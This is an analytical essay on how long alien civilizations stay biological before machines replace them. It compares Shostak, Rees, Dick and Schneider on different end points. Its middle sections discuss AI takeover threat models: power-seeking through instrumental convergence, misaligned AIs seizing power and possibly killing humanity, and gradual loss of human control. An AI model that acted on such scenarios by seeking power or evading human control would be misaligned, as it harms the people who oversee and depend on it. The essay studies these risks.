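So far, a thinking machine has counted as a mind. If minds have to be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be one, machines could take over all of a civilization's intelligent work without replacing any minds.

Schneider gives three reasons in her Nautilus essay to doubt that advanced machines would be conscious. First, silicon may be the wrong material. Carbon seems better suited to complex life, and for all we know chemical differences could matter for consciousness too. Second, engineers may avoid making conscious machines, since a company that sold them might face accusations of slavery. Third, a superintelligence might remove consciousness from itself to save effort. People use conscious attention mainly for new and difficult tasks, and an experienced driver on a familiar road hardly needs it, so a machine that had mastered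 everything might never need it.

The argument from efficiency is the weakest of the three. A superintelligence would still face unfamiliar things, such as unsolved scientific problems or other superintelligences, and nobody knows whether an unconscious system could handle them as well as a conscious one. Schneider herself was more optimistic in her chapter *Alien Minds*, where she argued that superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious, although we can't be certain.

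In response to the worry about silicon, functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature cry out and protect itself. On this view, a brain's material matters only if it changes what the brain's parts can do.

Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a version of Moravec's operation. Suppose that surgeons replace a patient's neurons one by one with chips that send exactly the same signals. The patient's behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that the sunrise looks red. If her experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, she would be badly wrong about her own experience for much of the operation, though otherwise rational. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that her experience would most likely continue.

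This argument assumes that a chip can do everything that matters in a neuron. The missing junctions in the fly model show that neurons do more than a simple wiring diagram records, but this is a practical difficulty that a better chip might overcome. A critic who thinks that only living cells can be conscious has to accept that people could lose all experience without anyone noticing, including themselves.

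Doctors may one day use chips to replace parts of the brain involved in attention or working memory, and Schneider proposes checking whether patients then lose some kind of experience. If they do, engineers could try other materials, and they might find that only chips made from biological neurons work. This experiment could reveal a faulty chip, but it would be less useful for a chip that reproduces all the signals of the part it replaces. A patient's brain produces her report, so such a chip would lead her to report that nothing has changed, whether or not that is true.

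Uploading raises a separate dispute about whether the copy would be the same person. Hayworth's *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) presents brain preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* bases its case on "patternism", the view that a self is a pattern that can move from one material to another. An essay in *Philosophy Now* replies that treating a person as the information in a brain is a mistake. Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) objects that a scan could leave the original alive. Two people would then remember the same life equally well, and they can't both be the person who lived it. Destroying the original wouldn't change whether the copy is that person.

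This dispute matters greatly to anyone considering the operation, but it hardly affects the date of full replacement. When the original brain dies, there is one fewer biological mind, whether the person survives in a computer or has died and left a convincing copy.

Whether machines can be conscious makes a bigger difference. If no machine is ever conscious, and only conscious beings have minds, a civilization can never pass the first or second threshold. A planet with one living person and a trillion highly intelligent machines would have only one mind, and none after that person died.

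## What the authors of the argument mean by the end of the biological phase

The best-known advocates of the short-window argument end the biological phase at different events, and most don't say that they have chosen one. Seth Shostak usually ends it when somebody invents a thinking machine. Martin Rees usually ends it when machines overtake people, and Steven Dick when machines are in the majority. Susan Schneider starts from the moment a species upgrades its own brains. All four sometimes give a short interval for one event and then draw a conclusion that depends on a later event.

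### Inventing a thinking machine

Shostak's clearest statement is in *Introduction* (2017), his editorial for a set of essays on the nature of aliens. He expects people to build machines with "artificial, generalized intelligence", which is human-level AI, within a century or two of developing radio transmitters and lasers. The starting date is less clear, because the first laser came about 60 years after radio. The century or two ends between 2000 and 2100 if counted from 1900, or between 2060 and 2160 if counted from 1960.

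Shostak's next sentence begins "We are engineering our successors", but a machine could match human intelligence without succeeding us. He then calls the machines the next intelligent species on Earth and says they are certain to dwarf our cognitive abilities, which would make them superintelligent. He has moved from human-level AI to succession and superintelligence, but his figure of a century or two applies only to human-level AI.

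He makes a similar jump in Motherboard's *The Dominant Life Form in the Cosmos Is Probably Superintelligent Robots*. He says a civilization with radio is within 50 years of computers and probably reaches AI 50 to 100 years after that, for a total of 100 to 150 years. He adds, "At that point, soft, squishy brains become an outdated model." But outdated things often stay in use for a long time, and his timeline doesn't include when brains would go out of use.

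It is less clear which end point Shostak's 2010 paper in *Acta Astronautica* uses, because its published summaries differ. In the abstract of a 2009 talk with almost the same title, Shostak writes that a species develops synthetic intelligence "shortly after" it invents communication technology. Edwards (2010), in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*, writes that civilizations probably invent their "thinking machine successors" within a few hundred years of radio. *Looking for E.T.?*, a Space.com article on the same paper, quotes Shostak as saying that they are at most a few hundred years from "changing their own paradigm of sentience to artificial intelligence". Changing a civilization's paradigm of sentience sounds like a much bigger step than inventing a thinking machine, which one laboratory could do. It suggests that AI has become the normal kind of mind. Yet both articles give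 an interval of a few hundred years.

Shostak has also used a lower threshold. IFLScience's *AI Aliens* quotes him as writing that AI researchers expect machines to beat humans on an IQ test by mid-century, and that any alien intelligence that visits us is therefore likely to be synthetic. A machine could outscore humans on an IQ test and still be unable to learn from work it did last week, so machines might reach this threshold well before human-level AI.

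In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury build on the work of Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach, who divide the history of life on Earth into six "megatrajectories", or major stages, from the origin of life to the appearance of intelligence and technology. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that postbiological evolution might be the seventh. AI "at least equivalent" to biological intelligence would trigger it, together with several other inventions, such as building things molecule by molecule and removing matter from stars. Human-level AI is therefore only part of their end point, and the other inventions could come much later. They give no number of years for the change.

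They also say explicitly that a civilization in the seventh stage need not abandon biology, even partly. What probably changes is the way it evolves, from natural selection to deliberate design. Nor does it matter to them whether advanced civilizations are best described as "being computers" or "having computers". They can leave this open because their argument is about heat. The largest amount of information, in bits, that a computer can process with energy ΔE at temperature T is

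$$I_{max} = \frac{\Delta E}{k_B\,T \ln 2}$$

where k<sub>B</sub> is a physical constant. The same energy therefore allows up to 30 times as much computation at 10 kelvin as at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Ćirković and Bradbury conclude that advanced civilizations would tend to move towards the cold outer parts of the Galaxy. A biological species that owned enormous computers would have much the same reason to put them there, so the conclusion doesn't require the aliens themselves to be machines.

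### Being overtaken

Rees, in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, writes that it may be only one or two more centuries before inorganic intelligence has "overtaken or transcended" humans. "Overtaken" compares abilities, which suggests superintelligence. But in the next sentence he calls organic human-level intelligence a brief interlude "before the machines take over", which suggests loss of control. The two expressions sound alike but describe different events. For example, chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s, but people still run chess tournaments.

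In a 2021 article quoted in Mind Matters' *Astronomer* (2021), Rees says we would be unlikely to catch an alien intelligence in the brief time when it was "still embodied in biological form". Taken literally, that time ends only when the last biological mind has gone, which would be a third end point.

Rees also says in the SETI League article that a flesh-and-blood civilization may be detectable for a few thousand years. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of one or two more centuries if both figures describe the biological phase. People have had radio for about 126 years, so another two centuries would bring the total to only about 326. Rees may mean that biological beings remain detectable long after machines overtake them. The biological phase would then last about three centuries if superintelligence ends it, and thousands of years if full replacement does. Or he may be counting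 from well before radio, since he measures the history of human technological civilization in millennia. He doesn't say which he means.

His forecasts also vary. Knapton (2015), in *Astronomer Royal*, reports that he told the Cheltenham Science Festival that "the overriding intelligence" would probably change within a few centuries. In remarks on a Michigan Tech page, he allows "maybe one more millennium" before electronic intelligence supersedes ours, which is much longer than one or two centuries. "Superseded" might mean something stronger than "overtaken", or he might have been less confident when he made those remarks.

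Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, describes several possible parts of one transition to a "machine-dominated culture", and says that cautious people expect such transformations to take centuries instead of decades. Machines surpass or enhance more and more human abilities. A powerful computer might go rogue and manipulate the world through the internet, or people might merge with computers and transcend biology. But people who merge with their machines might never lose control of their civilization, and a rogue computer could take control without killing anyone.

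Shostak has given two very different estimates of how quickly machines would overtake humanity as a whole. One is in his chapter on L in *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), a collection that Steven Dick and Mark Lupisella edited for NASA. Starting from a machine with the brainpower of one person, he expects machines to outstrip the entire human population within 50 years. He relies on Moore's law, which in his version means that computing capability per unit of cost doubles every 18 months. There were about 6.8 billion people in 2009, so the number of doublings needed is

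$$\log_2(6{,}800{,}000{,}000) \approx 32.7$$

which takes about 49 years. A year later, in *Looking for E.T.?*, he said it would take five years. Capability would then have to double about every eight weeks, far faster than Moore's law. The shorter figure makes more sense if machines direct their own evolution, as the article suggests they would. Comparing a machine with "all humanity combined" also assumes that individual intelligences can be added up like weights, which is doubtful for the reasons that make collective superintelligence hard to measure.

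In the *Cosmos and Culture* chapter, Shostak writes that "human dominance" is likely to end quickly once thinking machines exist. He moves here from intelligence to power, although a machine could outthink everybody and still do as it was told. The chapter also gives a reason to distinguish the end of dominance from the end of the species. Shostak sees no compelling biological reason why humans couldn't last for many millions of years, and argues that colonies in space would protect them from self-destruction. He adds that machine intelligence is unpredictable and could make this estimate either too long or too short.

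An article in Smithsonian Magazine goes further than Shostak, concluding from his argument that the lifetime of an advanced biological life form is "extremely short, since it will quickly be overtaken by artificial intelligence". This doesn't follow, because a biological life form can survive being overtaken.

Schneider is the most explicit about superintelligence. In *Alien Minds* she argues that alien civilizations will tend to have it. Her Nautilus essay calls the step from human-level AI to superintelligence "a short leap". In the UConn Today interview *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*, she says that Shostak, Dick and the physicist Paul Davies had argued for postbiological aliens without discussing superintelligence. That is a little unfair to Shostak, because his machine that outthinks all of humanity would certainly count as superintelligent.

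She also makes a more limited claim than the others in that interview, saying "I only claim that the most advanced civilizations will likely be post biological". This could be true even if most civilizations were biological, because the most advanced ones might be a small minority.

### A machine majority

Dick gives the most explicit definition in his 2003 paper, where he calls the universe postbiological if "the majority of intelligent life" has moved past flesh and blood. He notes that some biological intelligence must remain, since humans are an example, so his end point cannot be full replacement.

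However, the definition applies to a universe and doesn't carry over directly to a single civilization. A universe could have a machine majority because a few machine civilizations had grown enormous, even if most civilizations stayed biological. It also isn't obvious what to count. Dick counts civilizations when he estimates that only one in a million is biological. Within one civilization, we could count minds or measure how much thinking they do. Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio measure thinking in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, where they expect AI's thinking to far exceed that of organic brains.

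Dick sorts civilizations into three stages by L, the number of years they last:

- **Under 100 years: biological.** Such civilizations are scarce, but they are at a level comparable to ours, so searches for radio or light signals could find them.
- **100 to 1,000 years: hybrid.** Cyborgs, which combine people and machines, live alongside genetically engineered humans.
- **Over 1,000 years: postbiological.** Advanced AI is in charge of the picture, and direct searches for radio or light signals are unlikely to succeed.

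Dick dates the first stage from the computer instead of radio. This choice makes no difference on a scale of millions of years, but it matters for a stage that lasts only a century. The stage ends in 2045 if it began with the computer in 1945, but it ended in 2000 if it began with radio in 1900. The earlier date would mean that we are already in the hybrid stage, which is hard to believe unless carrying a phone counts as being part machine.

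He is less precise in his prose than in his stages. He says a postbiological universe is possible if L exceeds "a few hundred or a few thousand years", and elsewhere that biological technological civilizations are limited to "a few thousand years". The figures may be consistent if a century marks the end of the purely biological stage, a thousand years is the point by which he is almost certain that the transition is complete, and a few thousand years is a cautious upper limit. Otherwise, it is unclear whether his biological phase lasts 100 years or more than 1,000.

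Dick's end point also shifts. He argues that we don't live in a postbiological universe if L is less than a few hundred years, because civilizations would not have time to "conceive, design, construct, and launch their intelligent machines". But a civilization of eight billion people could do all of that by sending out ten thinking probes, and almost all of its minds would still be biological. Elsewhere he describes a postbiological universe as one in which "the psychology of biological beings no longer rules", which sounds more like loss of control.

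One reason for these shifts may be that he draws on forecasts of different events. Hans Moravec predicted a world in which cultural change has swept away the human race and its "artificial progeny" have usurped it. Ray Kurzweil expected people to have their brains scanned willingly and to live on as software. Frank Tipler, writing in 1994, thought people should be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human in thirty-odd years, but he didn't necessarily foresee a takeover and believed such machines would improve human well-being. All three forecasts support the arrival of human-level AI, but Tipler's doesn't support the idea that biological intelligence will soon be in the minority.

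Dick connects them with what he calls the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He argues that knowledge gives a society an advantage over its rivals, so a society that refuses to improve its intelligence puts itself at risk. If he is right, superintelligence is likely wherever it is possible. But a society could also improve its intelligence by giving every citizen a better computer, and we can't conclude from the principle alone whether the computers would end up in the majority.

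He considers the objection that people might refuse to let machines replace them. He admits that Moravec and Kurzweil may underestimate moral resistance, and remarks that the American controversy over abortion is minor compared with the replacement of the species. He answers that such objections may weaken over the longer term. That is reasonable if the transition can take a million years, but less convincing if it has to finish within a thousand.

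### Leaving biology behind

According to Motherboard, Schneider's "short window observation" is that a society that has learned to transmit radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. Upgrading is different from all four end points and could come before any of them. People could have memory implants, for example, before anyone built human-level AI, and their minds would still depend on living tissue.

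The same article reports that she expects people eventually to make "a wholesale switch to synthetic hardware". The short interval applies to the first upgrades, and the article gives no date for the wholesale switch. In her Nautilus essay, she says that the transition from biological to postbiological "may take only a few hundred years", but not which event starts the count. Because she counts living brains with strong enough enhancements as postbiological, those few hundred years could pass without anyone switching to a synthetic brain.

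Shostak makes the corresponding jump in *Electronic E.T*, where he says that a society with radio invents its successors within a few centuries. He predicts that AI will work with people's bodies for a while before they abandon their "wetware" and go fully digital. He jokingly compares this to putting an engine in a horse to make it faster, then deciding to get rid of the horse and build a Maserati. The few centuries apply to inventing the successors. He says only that people will abandon their bodies "eventually", though in the joke they get rid of the horse "pretty soon". But the article's opening applies the short interval to abandoning biology, saying that an alien species will probably shed its biological trappings "in rather short order".

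The comparison also leaves out the interests of whoever is replaced. A driver loses nothing by replacing a horse, but people who go fully digital would be replacing themselves, and some of them might object.

### The intervals side by side

The table gives the event that each interval most directly applies to. Several of these authors also describe later events in the same passage.

| Author | Year | Key words | End point | Stated length |
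|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 2003 | "majority of intelligent life" | Machine majority | Hybrid from 100 years and postbiological after 1,000; elsewhere "a few hundred or a few thousand years" |
| Ćirković and Bradbury | 2006 | AI "at least equivalent" to biological intelligence | Human-level AI and other key technologies | None |
| Shostak, in *Cosmos and Culture* | 2009 | "human dominance" | Loss of dominance | Soon after thinking machines; no figure from radio |
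| Shostak, in *Looking for E.T.?* | 2010 | "paradigm of sentience" | AI becomes the normal kind of mind | At most a few hundred years after communication technology |
| Shostak, in Motherboard | 2014 | "outdated model" | Invention of AI | 100 to 150 years after radio |
| Schneider, in Motherboard | 2014 | "short window observation" | Upgraded biology | Soon after radio |
| Schneider, in Nautilus | 2016 | "from biological to postbiological" | Postbiological minds, including enhanced living brains | A few hundred years, from no stated start |
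| Shostak | 2017 | "artificial, generalized intelligence" | Human-level AI | A century or two after radio and lasers |
| Rees | Undated | "overtaken or transcended" | Superintelligence | One or two more centuries, though detectable for a few thousand years |

Most of the stated lengths for the biological phase are a few centuries, but the authors agree less than this suggests. One who says "a few hundred years" may be counting to the first thinking machine, while another who says the same may be counting to a world where most minds are artificial.

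### A charitable reading

Many of these statements come from interviews, talks and short articles for the public, where readers don't expect every term to be defined. The two most technical texts are also the most careful. Dick places a hybrid stage of 900 years between biological and postbiological civilizations, so he doesn't think that one thinking machine completes the transition. Ćirković and Bradbury say explicitly that biology may remain.

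The argument also covers a much longer period than most AI forecasts. Dick recommends what he calls "Stapledonian" thinking, after Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher whose novels follow intelligent life across cosmic history. It means considering how biology and culture might evolve over astronomical periods. Dick contrasts a human timescale of 100 years and a historical one of 10,000 with an astronomical one of 14 billion. Rees and Livio write in Scientific American that the timescales of technological advance are less than a millionth of the time that lies ahead. To someone who works with such periods, the difference between inventing a thinking machine and handing a civilization over to it may look too small to mention, but whether it can safely be ignored depends on the conclusion being drawn.

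This reading fits Dick and Rees better than it fits some of Shostak's remarks. His figure of "at most only a few hundred years" could be right for the time until the first thinking machine but too short for the time until most minds are artificial.

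## How mixing end points changes the length of the interval

Shostak moves from one end point to another in remarks to BBC News that Marketplace (2010) quotes. A species invents thinking machines within a few hundred years of radio, he says, so "only for a few hundred years are you… a 'biological' intelligence". In an essay for Caltech alumni, he expects people to build thinking machines within two centuries of inventing radio. With that figure, the inference is:

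- Human-level AI comes within about two centuries of radio.
- Therefore, the biological phase lasts about two centuries.

If human-level AI ends the biological phase, the conclusion only repeats the premise, but if a later event ends it, the conclusion needs further premises.

### The missing premises

To get from human-level AI to a civilization without biological minds, the argument needs three more premises:

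1. Human-level AI soon leads to superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence soon ends biological control.
3. Loss of control soon ends biological minds.

Ending the phase at superintelligence requires only premise 1. Ending it at loss of control also requires premise 2, and ending it at full replacement requires all three.

The step from human-level AI to superintelligence has the most support, since most forecasts put the gap at a few years. But the AI Futures Project's model mainly predicts how well AI will do research on AI software, and it converts this into ability at other tasks only very roughly. Machines might therefore become superhuman AI researchers quickly and take much longer to surpass the best surgeons or diplomats.

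The claim that superintelligence ends biological control is more doubtful. A common argument for it relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs a strong version of this idea, which the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish. An AI could find some extra power useful without trying to take control, just as a delivery company wants more vans but doesn't try to overthrow the government. Thorstad's objection doesn't rule out people handing over control without any AI trying to take it.

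The weakest claim is that loss of control soon ends biological minds. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years if misaligned AIs seized power. Most of this risk comes from industrial expansion, in which machines might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the machines could eventually use. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough to prevent extinction.

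One commenter gives no more than a 10 to 15% chance that the machines would care even that much, which would make extinction far more likely. The estimate also differs from the chance of full replacement, because it counts people who agree to be uploaded as survivors. Redwood Research suggests that keeping people only as uploads would take fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive, perhaps around a trillionth of what the machines would eventually have. A slightly kind machine might prefer that option. If everyone agreed to be uploaded, no biological minds would remain, but humanity would not be extinct by this definition.

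Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, uses past events that resemble an AI takeover to estimate how likely one is. In this rough exercise, the expected share of the world under AI control is far larger than the chance of human extinction. This also suggests that the loss of human control and human extinction should have separate dates.

### One timeline from 1900

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2050, the expert panel's median year if it comes this century, and superintelligence follows three years later. Suppose also that the human population starts to shrink when superintelligence arrives, either because births stop or because the population falls by 1% a year. The dates are then:

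| End point | Date | Length of the biological phase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2050 | 150 years |
| Superintelligence | 2053 | 153 years |
| Loss of control | No agreed date | Unknown |
| Full replacement, if births stop in 2053 | About 2173 | About 270 years |
| Full replacement, if the population falls by 1% a year from 2053 | About 4330 | About 2,430 years |

The longest phase in the table is about 16 times the shortest, even though the machines arrive on the same dates in every row. Almost all of the difference comes from what happens to the population, which AI forecasts don't cover. Nobody has predicted that births will stop in 2053, and the two population rows only show how long a peaceful disappearance could take.

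Filling the gap for loss of control with someone else's forecast would not help, because the result would combine two different views of the future. Critch, for example, puts most of his probability for a gradual loss of control between 2030 and 2040. In this timeline, people would lose control before human-level AI arrived, which is not impossible.

### Delays add, but probabilities multiply

The table assumes that every event happens. If they all do, and people lose control as soon as superintelligence arrives, the delays add up. When births stop, for example, the total is

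$$150 + 3 + 120 = 273 \text{ years}$$

The chance that every event happens is a product. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving. If it does, there is an 80% chance that superintelligence follows, then a 50% chance that superintelligence ends biological control, and finally a 50% chance that loss of control ends biological minds. The chance of completing the whole chain is

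$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.16$$

Each step has at least a 50% chance, but the whole chain has only a 16% chance. The chance of reaching superintelligence is 64%, and the chance of reaching loss of control is 32%. Using Redwood Research's 25% for the final step lowers the chance of the whole chain from 16% to 8%. These figures cover only one route, and biological minds could also disappear in other ways, such as through a pandemic.

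The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applies this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He breaks the argument that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the overall probability at about 5%. Six premises that are each 61% likely would give the same result. With low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%.

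Splitting an argument into many steps might push the final probability down, because people may be reluctant to call any one step nearly certain. Carlsmith therefore also tries a version with three premises: people can build AI capable of strategic planning, safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. He again gets about 5%, though he doubts that rewording the argument removes much of the bias. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The same logic thus produces answers that differ by a factor of about 15, so a chain like this is useful mainly for finding where people disagree.

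### Why median dates don't add up

Delays can be added within a single possible future. Median delays, taken across many possible futures, usually can't. Suppose that each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking 100 years, and that the two are independent. The median for each step is one year, so it is tempting to expect a total of two years. But both steps are short in only

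$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

or 36% of cases. In another 48%, one step is short and the other is long, so the median total is 101 years.

Forecasts of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence are also lopsided. In the Metaculus forecasts for casens's question, the 12% chance alone of a gap longer than 50 years adds at least six years to the average, so the average is more than twice the median. The averages of successive gaps can be added, but an average is infinite if there is any chance that the event never happens.

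An event can also lack a median date, which is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. In the illustration, the chance of losing control through this chain never rises above 32%, so this outcome has no median date. An "expected year" for such an event is either undefined or applies only to the futures in which the event happens.

Superintelligence has a median date in the illustration, but it is later than 2053. Its overall chance is 64%, so its chance reaches 50% only once superintelligence has arrived in about 78% (0.5 / 0.64) of the futures that contain it. The experts polled by Forecasting Research gave human-level AI a 75% chance by 2065 if it comes this century, which is below that 78%. Even if superintelligence followed immediately, its median date would therefore be after 2065, at least 12 years later than the date in the timeline.

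### A mismatch on Metaculus

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compares three forecasts that seem to conflict. Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI in April 2026 and the first fully general AI in January 2031, 57 months later. But their median forecast for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was only 25.8 months.

Counting 25.8 months from April 2026 puts superintelligence in June 2028, two and a half years before general AI. The post's author treats the two as the same milestone. If superintelligence is harder to reach, the mismatch is even worse, because superintelligence should then arrive more than 57 months after April 2026.

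The definitions might explain part of it. To count as weakly general, an AI has to pass a fairly easy conversation test, do well on a language puzzle and school mathematics, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as fully general, it has to withstand two hours of questions from judges trying to expose it, and be able to assemble a detailed model Ferrari when connected to suitable robotic equipment. A machine with superhuman intellect could fail the full test because it controls the robotic equipment poorly.

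Readers also suggest that different people may have answered each question, and that some may have forgotten to update their forecasts. The first explanation is plausible because in October 2025, the page for casens's question listed 332 forecasters for the gap to superintelligence and about 1,700 for the date of weak AGI. Another reader points out that medians can't simply be subtracted, even if the same people answer all three questions consistently. The mismatch therefore suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

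In the gap question, the 25.8 months to superintelligence start at weak AGI, so the calculation should start in 2026 and give 2028. But people call both of the first two milestones "AGI", so a reader could easily start from 2031 by mistake and get 2033, almost five years later.

### Errors in both directions

Using the date of human-level AI as the date of full replacement makes the biological phase look too short. In the timeline, this gives 150 years instead of about 270 or 2,430, leaving out 45% or 94% of the phase. Shostak's remark to BBC News may involve this mistake if being a "biological" intelligence means having living brains.

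The opposite mistake makes human-level AI look too distant. Rees says that a flesh-and-blood civilization may be detectable for a few thousand years. A reader who took this as the time needed to build thinking machines would expect a civilization with 500 years of radio to have none. If that civilization followed the timeline, it would have had human-level AI for 350 years, possibly alongside billions of biological citizens.

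The difference matters most in calculations. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) uses a statistical version of the Drake equation in which biological intelligence has a median survival time of 1,000 years in the base case and a million in another scenario. "Survival" suggests that biological beings last until the end of the period, so the date when they invent AI would be the wrong end point. Replacing these values with Shostak's two centuries would divide the first by five and the second by 5,000.

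Moving the end point from human-level AI to superintelligence usually lengthens the biological phase by just a few years. Using full replacement as the end point adds more than a century if births stop and people live out their lives, though a catastrophe could make replacement much quicker. It adds thousands of years only if the population declines slowly. At 0.1% a year, for example, the phase would last about 23,000 years. That estimate depends on the assumed rate of decline, and no forecast supports that rate over another.

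### When the events come in a different order

The timeline assumes that human-level AI comes first, followed by superintelligence, loss of control and full replacement. Other orders are possible.

Brain emulations, or uploads, could come before any other human-level AI. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects them to begin a new era in the next century or so. A good emulation could do whatever mental work the original person could, so it would count as human-level AI. If most people then chose to upload, biological minds could become rare before anyone built a superintelligence. This order now looks unlikely on Earth, since Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s and other kinds of AI are improving quickly. It might be more likely on a planet where brain science advanced faster than computing.

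Biological beings could also lose control to many lesser machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might start. If people expect AI to replace a profession, companies stop training newcomers and students choose other careers. Human skills then decline before machines can do the whole job. A civilization that did this in every important field might become unable to run itself without machines before any single machine matched a person. Making each AI faithful to its designers would not solve the problem, because the pressure comes from competition between the people and companies that use AI.

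Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control might similarly lead to a ban or a revolt that changes the timeline. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. One country could lose control to its machines while its neighbour still kept them out, so the planet would have no single date for loss of control.

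If superintelligence arrived and stayed obedient, loss of control and full replacement could happen at the same time. For example, the machines might look after a population that freely chose to have no more children, and obey its members until the last one died.

Extinction could come before human-level AI. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) argues that this danger is probably common, because better medicine produces a large, crowded and mobile population, and the same science later makes deadly engineered microbes possible. Colonizing other planets is much harder, so everyone still lives on one world when the danger appears. Dick cites a broader estimate by the philosopher John Leslie, who gave our civilization a 70% chance of lasting another five centuries. In the other 30% of cases, a catastrophe might end the biological phase before there were any machines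 to take over.

Finally, biological minds might never disappear. Keeping people alive would take so few of the machines' resources that people and machines might coexist for as long as the machines lasted. The biological phase would then still be 150 years long if it ended with human-level AI in 2050, but it would last as long as the civilization if it ended only with full replacement.

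## Which conclusions depend on the end point

The biological phase can be 16 times longer with one end point than with another and still be short. The argument about machine aliens depends on how long the biological phase is relative to the machine phase, and on how many civilizations ever reach a machine phase.

### The ratio of biological to machine civilizations

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, shorten the Drake equation to N = ΓL, where Γ is the number of new civilizations that appear each year and L is their average lifetime. The same multiplication works for each phase. If civilizations stay biological for B years on average, ΓB of them are biological at any given time. If a share q of them go on to a machine phase that lasts M years on average, there are ΓqM machine civilizations. The ratio is

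$$\frac{N_{bio}}{N_{machine}} = \frac{\Gamma B}{\Gamma q M} = \frac{B}{qM}$$

so it doesn't matter how often civilizations appear. The biological share of the total is B / (B + qM).

Dick's claim that only one civilization in a million is biological is this formula with B at 1,000 years, M at a billion years and q at 1. Other values give very different results:

| Machine phase (M) | Share that reach it (q) | Biological phase (B) | Biological share |
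|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1 | 150 years | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 | 1,000 years | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion years | 1 | 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.5 | 150 years | 23% |
| 1,000 years | 0.5 | 5,000 years | 91% |

If machines last a billion years, they outnumber biological civilizations whichever end point is used. If they last only 1,000 years and half of all civilizations produce them, the two kinds are equally common when the biological phase lasts 500 years. In the combined timeline, that phase lasted 150 years with human-level AI as the end point and about 2,430 years with full replacement after a slow population decline. Machines would then be in the majority with the first end point, and biological civilizations with the second.

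There are arguments for lifetimes short enough to make a machine phase of 1,000 years plausible. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) assumes that the Galaxy has a million habitable planets, that each supports life for about five billion years, and that each produces one technological civilization in that time. A new civilization then appears every 5,000 years on average. If civilizations typically lasted longer than that, there would usually be more than one at a time, and we have found no others. On these assumptions, the upper limit on a civilization's typical lifetime, including its machine phase, is 5,000 years. A biological phase of 150 years would take up 3% of that, and one of 2,430 years would take up almost half.

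The limit depends on the assumption that every habitable planet produces a civilization. If only one in a thousand does, the limit rises to five million years, and machines can again dominate.

Machines could also last a long time but be active for little of it. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) calls the active fraction of a civilization's lifespan its duty cycle, and applies the term to civilizations that collapse and recover. Machines that survived for a million years with a duty cycle of 0.1% would be active for only 1,000 years.

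### Steady formation

The formula assumes that civilizations have appeared at a steady rate for longer than a machine phase lasts. Balbi and Ćirković call a constant rate unrealistic, partly because habitable planets have formed at different rates over the Galaxy's history.

In *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, Ćirković gives an example of a sudden change in how often complex life develops. Suppose that for the Galaxy's first 11 billion years, complex life developed on only one suitable planet in a million, perhaps because gamma-ray bursts kept causing mass extinctions. Suppose also that the bursts then became rarer, and that for the past billion years complex life has developed on 90% of suitable planets. Most civilizations would then be young, and their machines would have had less time to accumulate.

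To see how much this matters, suppose that civilizations began to appear T years ago and that no machine civilization has died out since. Those younger than B are still biological, and a share q of the older ones are machine civilizations, so the ratio becomes

$$\frac{B}{q\,(T - B)}$$

With B at 1,000 years and q at 1, Dick's figure is almost unchanged if civilizations began to appear a billion years ago. If they began to appear a million years ago, there is about one biological civilization for every thousand machine ones. Biological civilizations would be in the majority only if the first appeared less than 2,000 years ago, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in a galaxy about 12 billion years old.

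### Civilizations that stay biological

A bigger problem for Dick's figure is that B is an average over all civilizations, including any that never reach the end point. Suppose that 99% of civilizations lose control to their machines after 200 years and that the machines last a billion years. The other 1% keep control, and they also last a billion years. The average biological phase is then

$$0.99 \times 200 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \approx 10 \text{ million years}$$

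and about 1% of civilizations are biological at any given time. Without the exceptions, it would be about one in five million.

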